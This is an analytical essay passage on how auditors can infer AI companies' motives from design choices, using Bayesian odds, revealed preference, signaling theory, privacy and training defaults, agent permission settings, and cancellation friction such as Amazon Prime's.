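The third row adds the probabilities of the first two. An auditor who never checks whether the line is a script ends up with a probability close to 50%, so the tests for emergent behavior are worth running. In the last row, the absence of a guilt message is mild evidence in the company's favor, so an auditor who records only the bad features will overestimate how many companies put retention first.

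### Arguing about the numbers

Nobody knows these probabilities. An auditor can count how many companion apps have guilt messages, but can't directly count how many retention-first companies have them without knowing which companies put retention first.

Fairfield and Charman (2017) faced the same difficulty when they applied Bayes' rule to single cases in political science in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*. They concede that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they think the exercise helps scholars who disagree about a conclusion find out exactly where they disagree.

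That works for the guilt message. A trusting colleague who starts at odds of 1 to 19 (5%) would end at about 50% after the memory default and the script, while a cynic who starts at even odds would end at 95%. They would still disagree, but the script would have raised the trusting colleague's estimate a lot.

A third colleague accepts the odds of 1 to 4 but thinks that 6% of well-meaning companies, not 2%, would ship the line, because people who write companion characters like melodrama. That lowers the ratio from 15 to 5 and the result from 83% to 62%. This colleague and the auditor disagree only about that percentage, and they can look for evidence on it. Hobbyists also build companion chatbots and give them away, and they earn nothing when people stay longer. If guilt messages are common in those chatbots, 2% was too low.

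### Counting one decision once

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each feature adds independent evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another app has a guilt message, a reward for logging in seven days in a row, and a discount that expires in ten minutes. Each is five times as probable from a retention-first company. An auditor who multiplies all three ratios gets 125. This raises the odds from 1:4 to about 31:1, a probability of 97%.

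Now suppose the developer made only one decision, to buy a ready-made kit for companion apps that came with all three features. Once the auditor knows about the kit, the second and third features are nearly certain whatever the developer's priorities are, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. The odds are then 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%.

For each further feature, the auditor should ask how probable it is under each hypothesis *given the features already counted*. Features are often partly independent of each other. Suppose the kit has a switch for each feature, and the developer turned off the login rewards but kept the guilt message. Keeping the message was then a separate decision, and so would be rewriting it to make it sadder.

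The same problem comes up when an auditor compares companies. If nine apps copy login rewards from a successful one, the ten apps are not ten independent signs that the industry puts retention first.

### Revealed preference

Many people would say that this is too cautious, and that what a company does shows what it wants. Economists have a similar theory, called revealed preference. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to remove unobservable things like utility from economics and work only from what people choose. If a shopper who can afford either an apple or an orange takes the orange, the choice reveals a preference for the orange. By the same reasoning, a company that could have shipped its app without the guilt message, but shipped it with the message, preferred to include it.

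Inferring a company's preferences from a design choice requires knowing what alternatives it had. Someone who buys an orange from a shop with no apples hasn't shown that they prefer oranges to apples. Similarly, if every model a company could afford pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye, shipping one shows at most that the company preferred this to having no product.

Inferring a preference from a choice also requires knowing what the chooser believed. In Beck's example, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado and eats a whole spoonful. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists who define preferences as choices misdescribe their own work, because the preferences they use determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Companies also act on mistaken beliefs.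 The team behind the late-night card described earlier may have believed that a chat helps people fall asleep. If so, the team was wrong about sleep but may not have meant to keep users awake.

Beck describes a further objection, that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than the choice. If someone claims that a company ships addictive features because it prioritizes engagement, but means by "prioritizes engagement" only that it ships addictive features, the explanation is circular. Beer's maxim about the purpose of a system has the same weakness when people use it to explain a design.

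### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from errors

An auditor can't, in general, get around these problems by observing more, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether an AI system that learns what people want by watching them could work out a person's goals without knowing in advance what kinds of mistakes the person makes.

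In their setup, a policy, π, lists what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, scores each possible action by how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation of the person is any planner and reward function that together produce the observed behavior, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.

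Even so, every reward function is compatible with the observed behavior, because for any set of goals there is a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) that would lead to that behavior. One such planner produces the same behavior whatever the goals are. For example, a woman who eats breakfast every morning could want to starve but be extremely bad at choosing actions that achieve her goal.

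Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help us rule out silly ones like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and show that some silly explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the woman wants nothing and acts on reflex. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is barely longer and predicts the same behavior. In that version, her goals are the opposite of the original ones, and she always picks what is worst by those goals.

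The proof assumes a programming language that can express operations like "reverse the sign" briefly, as ordinary languages can. The researchers also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is longer than the silly ones because it has to specify many particular human biases.

People can guess one another's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have derived these assumptions from observation alone.

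The result applies to companies only by analogy, because the theorem is about a single agent with fixed goals, whereas a company consists of many people, some of whom leave. But auditors face a similar ambiguity. A company that wants people to keep coming back, and is good at achieving that, could build the same app as a company that wants to help people but wrongly believes that coming back proves it has helped. Either company could have made OpenAI's August 2025 statement that returning users show ChatGPT to be useful.

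To choose between these explanations, the auditor has to assume something about the company's competence. The auditor can plausibly assume that a company that tests button colors on a million people also knows how its notifications affect their evenings. This is less plausible for a four-person startup. Either way, the auditor should state the assumption in the report so that the company can dispute it.

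A company's goals are easier to infer than a person's in one respect, because companies keep records. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens, and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be calling because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. These goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move. Someone who could see Alice's reasoning would know whether she was relying on the odds or on Bob's confidence.

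A launch memo can do the same for a company, but only if its labels mean what they seem to mean, a caveat the researchers also attach to the poker example. A dashboard line called "user value" may count minutes of use, so the auditor needs to find out what it measures.

### Cheap talk

The company could also tell everyone what it wants. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't directly make the sender better or worse off. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can be useful, and use the example of a job applicant called Sally to show when.

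A firm can give Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would enjoy the demanding job only when she is able to do it, and would otherwise be miserable, she has no reason to lie about her ability and the firm can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she wants it either way. She will then claim to be able whether or not she is, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

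Every company would like people to believe that it puts its users first, so saying so is little evidence that it does. Some statements by AI companies are more credible. A company that sells a coding assistant and warns customers not to use it for legal advice is probably telling the truth, because both the company and the customer lose if the customer relies on it in court.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case in between, where the sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. The sender then reveals only a range that contains the truth, and under certain assumptions, more information can get through when the two sides' interests are closer. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT lecture, includes a version simple enough to calculate.

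Suppose a company's real concern for its users lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company would like the public to believe that the figure is higher by some amount *b*. The public knows *b* and wants to be as accurate as possible. The boundaries θ between the ranges that the company can credibly report must satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

If *b* is 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, with the boundary at 0.3. If the public hears the weaker message, it guesses 0.15, the middle of the lower range. If it hears the stronger one, it guesses 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A company whose true figure is 0.2 wants people to believe it is 0.3, so it sends the weaker message, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. If *b* is 0.02, up to five messages are possible. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

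Companies have little reason to fear that the public will think too well of them, so their general statements about values are probably uninformative. Specific promises can be more informative because outsiders can catch a company breaking them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and verifiable statements, where the speaker can stay silent but can't lie, at the other. A published policy falls somewhere in between.

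### Costly signals

A signal is more believable when it is harder to send for people who would be using it to mislead. Michael Spence made this argument about education in the 1970s and later shared the Nobel economics prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the background to the prize. Spence assumed that education does not make workers more productive, but that productive workers find it easier. If employers pay more to people with a degree, and the degree is hard enough, only the productive workers will get one, so employers can tell the workers apart. This works only if getting the degree is sufficiently harder for the less productive workers.

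That condition matters for AI products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nightly time limit would cost any companion app $10 million in lost sales and bring in $6 million from approving parents. A company that cares only about money would lose $4 million, so it doesn't introduce the limit. A company that would also pay $5 million for its users to sleep better counts a net gain of $1 million, so it does. An outsider can then tell the two companies apart by whether they have the limit. If approving parents would bring in $12 million instead, both companies would introduce the limit, and an outsider would learn nothing about either from it.

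A sacrifice is therefore better evidence when the company doesn't advertise it. A company that drops a profitable notification without telling journalists gets no publicity to offset the lost profit.

Most features that earn money are weak evidence of what a company is optimizing for, since companies of every kind want money. The scripted guilt message is strong evidence, but only because a company that put its users first would turn down the money it earns.

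A 2023 brief by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applies costly signals to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands, such as a public commitment to test models, which the company will pay for if it backs out.
- Sunk costs, which it pays at the start, such as building test facilities.
- Installment costs, which it goes on paying, such as continued verification of its systems.
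- Reducible costs, which it pays up front but can recover later, such as making its models easier to interpret.

Installment costs are probably the most useful evidence of what a company wants now, because the company could stop paying them next month. A test facility from 2023 is evidence of what it wanted then. CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

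Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos Preview is a possible example of a costly choice. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model but did not intend to release it to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at cyberattacks for a broad release, and gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. Giving up general sales of its most capable model is better evidence of caution than a blog post saying the company is cautious. But the net cost is hard to estimate, because the announcement also advertised the capability of Anthropic's models to potential customers, and a major attack carried out with the model might have cost far more than the lost sales.

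Restraint can also come from outside the company. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models a few months later, reportedly at the request of the US government, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). To an outside observer, the two decisions look much alike. If the report is right, OpenAI's decision is much better evidence of how it deals with the government than of what it would have done on its own.

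### Listing the rivals

In the odds calculation, "the company doesn't put retention first" covers many possible explanations for a feature, and an auditor who has thought of only one of them will underestimate how probable the feature is without the bad motive. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, describes a method for the same problem in its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. First, a group of people from different backgrounds lists every possible explanation, because people are poor at thinking of them all. The analysts then draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and look for the evidence with the most "diagnosticity", meaning the evidence that best separates one hypothesis from another. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help them choose between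 hypotheses, even if it looks alarming.

At least five rivals to a retention motive belong in the table for almost any AI product.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| User demand | People asked for the feature, keep it when they can easily turn it off, and complain when it disappears |
| Imitation | The feature appears soon after a competitor's, and copies details that make no sense in the new product |
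| Technical limits | Competitors with similar resources have the same problem, and it shrinks as methods improve |
| Legal duty | The feature appears only in places where a law or an official request applies, or changes on the date when one takes effect |
| Haste | The release has many other rough edges, including some that cost the company money |

Haste is a common excuse, and fairly easy to test. Careless mistakes should hurt the company about as often as they help it. If a rushed release contains eight billing and cancellation errors, and each was equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance that all eight would favor it is 1 in 256. That figure can mislead if the auditor counts only the errors customers complain about, because they tend to keep quiet about undercharges, so the auditor needs to check the whole release.

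Some alternative explanations can be true alongside the retention motive. A company may copy a competitor's login rewards because they keep people coming back. Imitation then explains where the idea came from, but not why the company wanted it. User demand can also coexist with the retention motive. People may sincerely ask for a companion that misses them, and the company may be glad to supply one because it keeps them coming back.

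### What makes a feature diagnostic

Auditors can use the following checklist to decide which features to investigate. Few features will meet all five conditions, and one that meets only the first is rarely worth publicizing.

1. A workable alternative existed. The best proof is a competitor that sells much the same thing without the feature, as Nomi does without Linky's slot machines. An alternative that would have doubled the price doesn't count for much.
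2. The company knew the effect. A trial result is ideal. Failing that, the auditor can show that the company measures things of this kind routinely, and should then state openly that the company's knowledge is an assumption.
3. The choice cost the company something. The cost may be revenue, bad press or staff time. A guilt message that took a writer and two engineers a month is better evidence than one that came free with a kit.
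4. The feature lasted after notice. This applies to emergent behavior too, provided the company could have removed it at reasonable cost.
5. Rival motives predict something else. If user demand, imitation, technical limits, legal duty and haste would all have produced the same feature, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the auditor should look at a different feature. If one of them predicts a difference that the auditor can check, such as a guilt message that vanishes in countries with stricter consumer law, that check should come before any claim about motive.

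## Defaults: what happens to users who change nothing

A company could nearly always have shipped a switch in the other position, so an auditor who studies defaults rarely has to prove that an alternative existed. Defaults also reach more people than most design choices do, because most users never open the settings menu.

### How much a default matters

The best measurements come from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Employees traditionally had to sign up for them. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 years of research on automatic enrollment, in which the employer enrolls everyone and lets them opt out. At one large company, automatic enrollment raised participation among employees with 3 to 15 months' service from 37% to 86%. Financial incentives had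 a much smaller effect. When another employer with automatic enrollment stopped matching its employees' contributions, participation dropped by 8 percentage points.

Later work made the effect look smaller. At other large employers, automatic enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months but by 31 to 34 after three years. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect on savings. Based on employees' first year alone, automatic enrollment adds as much to their accounts as contributing another 2.2% of pay. The figure falls to 0.6% after accounting for people who would have started saving later anyway, employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early, and savings they withdraw when they change jobs.

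A default decides what most people do at first, but their later decisions can undo much of it. A saver, for example, can withdraw the money. Chatbot users have less chance to undo a default that allows training on their chats, because nobody can withdraw a conversation from a finished model. Anthropic tells users in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that switching training off keeps their stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of models it has already trained.

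An auditor can reasonably assume that a large AI developer knows most people will keep whatever settings it chooses. The developer can count how many users change them, and the research on defaults was well known enough to help shape American pension law in 2006. Pension studies can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users change their settings.

### Training on conversations

Developers have already collected much of the text on the public web, and their users' conversations are a large new supply. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default. A year later, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still did.

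The companies describe their own rules fairly openly. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* is the most plainly worded and says that data sharing is "enabled for you by default" on personal plans. The other details below come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and help pages from Google and Meta. The regional exception for Meta comes from Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

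| Company | What it does with a consumer's conversations | How the user can stop it | Who gets different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them, on free and paid personal plans alike | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Business, Enterprise, Edu and API customers, who have to opt in |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the model improvement setting is on | Switch the setting off | Business, government, education and API customers |
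| Google | Trains on them if "Keep Activity" is on, as it is by default for adults | Switch it off, and lose Gemini's link to Gmail, Maps, Photos and other apps | Under-18s. Administrators control the settings on work accounts |
| Meta | Trains on them | Delete the conversations | People in Brazil and Europe, who could opt out as of November 2024 |

OpenAI may still train on some of the data of a user who has switched off training in ChatGPT. If the user gives a reply a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has separate controls for training on full coding environments, which the ChatGPT switch doesn't affect.

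When users lose features by changing a default, that is stronger evidence that the company wants them to keep it. Someone who turns off Google's Keep Activity setting can no longer ask Gemini to look something up in Gmail or Google Calendar. OpenAI once put chat history and training under one toggle. It later separated them, as Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reported, so OpenAI had linked them by choice and not out of technical necessity. Google may have a better reason, since a connected assistant has to handle a lot of personal data. But even with Keep Activity off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and uses the last 24 hours of them as context for Gemini's replies, which should be long enough to find an email.

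Google is more cautious with recordings. It doesn't use people's audio, or the video they share with Gemini Live, to improve its services unless they switch this on. It also doesn't use Gemini chats to choose advertisements, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and it promises to tell users if that changes. Meta, by contrast, announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize content and advertisements in most regions (Meta, 2025). *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) records the matching change in Facebook's privacy policy.

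### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic used to be the exception. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an entry in a public archive of changes to companies' terms.

Anthropic wrote in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025) that it was "now giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". Users already had that choice, but the update changed what Anthropic would assume about people who didn't make one. Anthropic said the data would help it detect harmful content and make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. If users agreed, it would also keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

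Existing users saw a pop-up window. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a prominent black "Accept" button and a small toggle for training that was already on. Because the button also covered the new terms, users who wanted to refuse training had to switch off the toggle and then press "Accept". Anyone who pressed the button without changing the toggle agreed to both the terms and training. The Decoder gave the deadline as September 28. Anthropic's announcement now gives October 8, after which users had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

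This resembles what pension researchers call active choice, in which an employer requires everyone to state a contribution rate by a deadline. Beshears and colleagues studied a company that went back from active choice to waiting for employees to sign up. Three months after employees joined, enrollment was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and enrollment under the sign-up system took two and a half years to catch up. So a company can get a quick answer from nearly everyone without choosing it for them. Anthropic also set a deadline and required an answer, but it preselected one.

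The toggle's default position is better evidence of what the developer is optimizing for than the policy change is. Any developer that wanted more data might start asking users for it, and this one could have asked with two equally prominent buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow". Switching the toggle on in advance mainly adds data from people who weren't paying attention. It's hard to think of another reason to do it, except that a designer copied competitors.

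Some evidence also favors Anthropic. It showed existing users the window and emailed them about the change, when it could have changed the terms quietly. It also left old chats out of training unless someone resumed them. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* called opting out very easy. A company that wanted to hide the change would have done less. Anthropic most likely wanted the data, was prepared to tell people so, and preferred not to rely on users opting in.

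The old default signaled respect for privacy through a small, ongoing sacrifice, since Anthropic gave up data that its competitors collected. Anthropic later stopped making that sacrifice. Citing the old default as proof of its respect for privacy would have been correct in 2024 but no longer correct by the end of 2025.

### Who gets the opposite default

The most useful test of a default is whether the company sets the opposite default for customers who can insist on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for training data. OpenAI already has an opt-in system that lets API customers share their data project by project.

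King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers get privacy by default and the public doesn't, but some paying customers don't get it either. Someone who pays for ChatGPT Pro or Claude Max gets the consumer default, while a hobbyist who spends five dollars on OpenAI's API gets the business one. The hobbyist has no bargaining power, so bargaining power can't fully explain the difference.

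The comparison does show that these companies can run a popular chatbot without training on its conversations, because they already do so for businesses. That practice would contradict any claim by either company that the product needs the data to function.

Contracts and law would produce different privacy defaults for consumers and for business and API customers, even at a company that cared equally about everyone's privacy. A hospital or law firm often can't lawfully give its clients' records to a supplier for the supplier's own use, so a developer that wants such customers can't use their data that way. API customers, including hobbyists, may also be sending in other people's information. The difference in defaults therefore doesn't settle why consumers get less protection.

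Developers can also argue that they need ordinary people's conversations, not just those of enthusiasts who would opt in. Microsoft, in a passage King and colleagues quote, says that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultural references. There is also a free-rider problem. Each person's chats add almost nothing to the model, so even someone who would like everybody to contribute has little reason to find the setting and opt in. These are decent arguments for wanting a high participation rate, and OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone" summarizes them. King and colleagues regard that label as an attempt to make users feel guilty, which seems a bit harsh, though OpenAI also benefits when users contribute.

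A company's response to local law can also count against it. By late 2024, Meta let people in Brazil and Europe opt out of training, so it could have offered the same option elsewhere. As of May 2026, Joshi and colleagues still listed Meta AI as a chatbot whose users can't opt out. Local law probably explains why Europeans have the option, but not why Americans lack it. The default for people whom no law or contract protects is generally the best guide to what a company prefers, because nobody else chose it. Meta's choices show that it wants the data, though not enough to leave Europe over the opt-out, but they don't show that it thinks the practice harms anyone.

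Minors are a second comparison group. Google wrote in November 2024 that Gemini's activity setting is on by default for adults and that users under 18 can choose to turn it on. Microsoft doesn't train its Copilot chatbot on signed-in users under 18. OpenAI leaves it to parents to manage the training setting on linked teen accounts. As King and colleagues point out, children can't legally consent to such training, so Google and Microsoft may be managing a legal risk. Still, both companies have shown that a developer can treat a group of consumers differently when it has a reason to.

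All this makes the training default poor evidence for comparing companies, because if all six developers do the same thing, it can't show which cares least about privacy. The details that vary are more informative, such as a toggle that starts on, a switch that disables Gmail, or the lack of a switch.

### Memory and public sharing

When King and colleagues did their research in 2025, memory of past conversations was on by default in ChatGPT and Copilot. Google added it to Gemini that August, also on by default but at first for only one model, according to TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to*. The Florida Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint* (2026) that this default led ChatGPT's users to engage more, whereas OpenAI has promoted memory as a way to make ChatGPT more helpful.

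The innocent explanation is stronger for memory than for training, because memory benefits the user directly. A feature that is off by default may never reach the people it would help. Beshears and colleagues describe a survey of employees at one large American company in which 68% thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to start saving more soon, but only 3% did. Those employees knew that the pension plan existed, whereas someone who is tired of repeating things to a chatbot may not know that it can remember.

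Memory helps the company too, because a chatbot that knows someone well is harder to leave. Google now lets people import their memories and chats from rival chatbots, which suggests it thinks memory keeps some of them from switching. A company would choose the same default whether it wanted to help users or to keep them, which is why the default barely changed the odds for the companion app.

A company could ask users whether they want memory the first time it would be useful. This would serve forgetful users without deciding for them. Google may already have to do something like this in Europe, because it relies on users' consent for Memory under EU and UK law, and European law doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent. For training, it instead claims a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require asking first. If Google asks Europeans before turning memory on but turns it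 on by default for everyone else, it has already built a way to ask and uses it only where the law requires. An auditor could check this in an afternoon by opening one new account in Europe and one elsewhere.

Developers have been quicker to reverse decisions about public sharing. In 2025 people discovered that search engines were listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and OpenAI removed the feature within days of the outcry. Users had to tick a box to make a shared chat searchable, so this wasn't strictly a default, but many evidently hadn't understood what the box did. King and colleagues found that Amazon also lets search engines list shared chats from its Nova chatbot, with the user's name removed. Joshi and colleagues report that many Meta AI users pressed "share" without realizing that anyone could then find the conversation.

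OpenAI retreated quickly on searchable chats, but it has kept training on users' chats by default, even though major newspapers have been writing about opt-out training since 2024. Anthropic has since adopted the same default. One explanation is that searchable chats were worth little to OpenAI and training data is worth a lot. Another is that a stranger can immediately read a searchable chat about someone's divorce, while the harm from training on it is uncertain and hard to trace. Both explanations are probably true, so the contrast is only modest evidence of how much OpenAI values the data.

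### Permission to act

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its developer has to decide whether it asks before every action, asks only before risky ones, or acts without asking. Asking slows the agent down, but an agent that never asks will occasionally destroy something.

A default that makes an agent ask for approval isn't always more considerate than one that lets it act freely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 40 actions to finish a task and each approval takes the user ten seconds. Approving every action takes nearly seven minutes. If one action in 2,000 ruins five hours of work, letting the agent act freely loses the user an average of six minutes per task, so a company that cared only about its users' time could reasonably choose that default. For someone working on a hospital's live database, where a mistake might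 ruin fifty hours of work, the average loss is an hour per task, and the agent should obviously ask.

These figures also depend on people reading the requests. After the thirtieth, many will approve whatever appears, so the cautious default will take seven minutes of their time and prevent very little.

Whether a developer offers the middle option, asking only about actions that can't be undone, is therefore the most revealing choice. If only 4 of the 40 actions are irreversible, asking about those takes 40 seconds and prevents most of the damage. A developer that can identify such actions but offers only "always ask" and "never ask" hasn't worked very hard on the problem, whichever it makes the default.

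A company can also set a cautious default without giving up much. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, required the user's approval before editing files or running commands, and the option to skip approval had "dangerously" in its name. The name is good evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk. But programmers change settings more readily than most people, so a developer can ship the careful setting, expect many customers to switch it off, and point to the warning after an accident. The protections that remain when users skip approval are better evidence of the developer's caution than the default is.

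Gemini Spark, Google's agent for general tasks, can edit files on a Mac only in folders that the user has connected, which is a cautious default. But it works only with Keep Activity on, so anyone who wants the agent also has to let Google train on their chats. For web browsing, Google tells users to supervise Gemini closely and interrupt it if needed. It also warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data unexpectedly, though Spark may well ask before it buys anything. An agent that needs close supervision saves its user less time, and Google presumably knows that many people will not be watching.

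To compare an agent's defaults on business and individual accounts, an auditor should find out whether an employer can stop its staff from turning off the agent's permission prompts, and whether the agent starts with stricter permissions on business accounts. If business accounts do start with stricter permissions, the developer has built a safer version and chosen not to give it to individuals by default. Different defaults may still be right for both groups, because an employer has to answer to its clients for a wiped database, while a hobbyist may lose only a weekend's work.

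## Friction: what the product makes easy and what it makes hard

A coding agent's permission prompts are friction that can protect the user. Friction can also protect a company's income, as when a website hides its cancel button. To tell the two apart, an auditor can measure *asymmetry*, the difference in effort between doing what the company wants and doing the opposite.

The auditor measures asymmetry in three ways. The first is to count the steps in each direction from the same starting page. The second is to time both routes, because canceling by phone may be a single step that takes forty minutes. The third is to copy out the wording of both choices and check whether either is meant to make people feel bad. It's best to report the three results separately, since nobody knows how to weigh hurtful wording against extra steps.

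Some asymmetry protects users from mistakes. For example, a confirmation prompt can keep someone from accidentally deleting years of conversations. The extra step belongs on whichever choice is harder to undo, which for subscriptions is usually joining. People can reverse a mistaken cancellation in a minute, but they may pay for months before noticing a mistaken subscription. A designer worried about mistakes would therefore make signing up slightly slower than canceling.

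### Amazon Prime

Amazon did the reverse, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which sued the company in June 2023 over its Prime subscription. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the cancellation process that American subscribers faced from 2016 until about April 2023. Amazon called the process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long, arduous Trojan War.

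| | Joining | Canceling on a computer | Canceling on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks or taps | One or two | At least six | At least eight |
| Where it starts | A prominent button during checkout | The eleventh link in the third column of a menu | The account menu |
| Pressure | To decline, shoppers clicked "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" | Warning icons, and a page about the benefits the subscriber had used | A similar page about benefits |

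The button marked "End Membership" only started the cancellation process. Three more pages followed. The last had five options, and only the final one ended the subscription immediately. Along the way, subscribers saw "Remind Me Later" four times.

The number of clicks needed to cancel doesn't measure how easily customers get lost. A group of Amazon employees who studied the process found that some customers left it early, wrongly believing they had canceled. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, called the FTC's complaint "weak tea" because its main evidence was four extra clicks. That objection would be reasonable if clicks were the FTC's only evidence, since a person who knows the route can click six times in well under a minute.

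Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents that Insider obtained in 2022. Friction may not explain the whole drop. Iliad's second page offered cheaper ways to pay, including discounts for students and people on government assistance, so some subscribers may have stayed because they got a better deal.

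Whether people who didn't cancel kept using Prime would help show if they had been persuaded or obstructed. Those who changed their minds should keep using it, while those who gave up or got lost often won't. The FTC alleges that some of the people who entered Iliad and failed to cancel used no Prime services in the following 30 days. The public complaint redacts the percentage, but it is the number to ask for in any similar case.

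The FTC also alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. If so, keeping people from leaving was an optimization target. In a 2021 memo, the Prime team asked "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" and raised the possibility of one-click cancellation for everyone. The executives in charge made no changes at that point.

Most of the documents the FTC quotes are about joining Prime, and they suggest a different finding. Amazon judged its Prime team by the number of subscribers and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated. The design team wanted to stop people from signing up by accident. At a meeting in June 2019, Neil Lindsay, the executive responsible for Prime, raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, an idea he called "scary". His colleague Russell Grandinetti, who had authority over both teams,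 allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups".

In September 2020, Amazon's Prime team gave shoppers a plain "No thanks" button and displayed the price more clearly. Subscriptions fell, and that December the executives restored the old design. On this account, the executives accepted accidental subscriptions, whether or not they wanted them. They knew people were joining unknowingly, had tried a remedy that worked, and withdrew it because it reduced subscriptions.

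Amazon disputed the FTC's account. *High-stakes Amazon trial against US FTC could set precedent for subscriptions* (Swift, 2025) reported that the company was expected to argue at trial that customers had "multiple simple methods" of stopping the charges. The judge had already ruled for the FTC on one of its three claims under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. But Courthouse News reported that he found competing evidence on whether Iliad was "simple," as the law requires, and left that question for the trial.

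Amazon and the FTC settled in September 2025, two days after opening arguments, so no court answered the question. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and the FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt, and that Amazon said it works "incredibly hard" to make joining and canceling clear and simple. The settlement requires Amazon to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay, which in effect limits how much harder canceling can be than joining.

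If the FTC's account is right, someone who had only counted the clicks Amazon required to cancel would have guessed correctly that the company tracked internally how many cancellations it prevented. But the case doesn't show how often such guesses are right. The FTC chose a company it already suspected, and few investigators of AI products can demand the files that could prove their guesses wrong.

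### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Many people say goodbye to a companion app before they leave it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. The rate could exceed half in long conversations. An app can easily detect a goodbye, and its reply is the last chance to keep the user there.

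The researchers collected 200 responses to farewells from each of six companion apps. They call these "1,200 real farewells" in their abstract, but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion before the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". The study therefore measures how the apps respond to this kind of user, not how often the public receives such responses.

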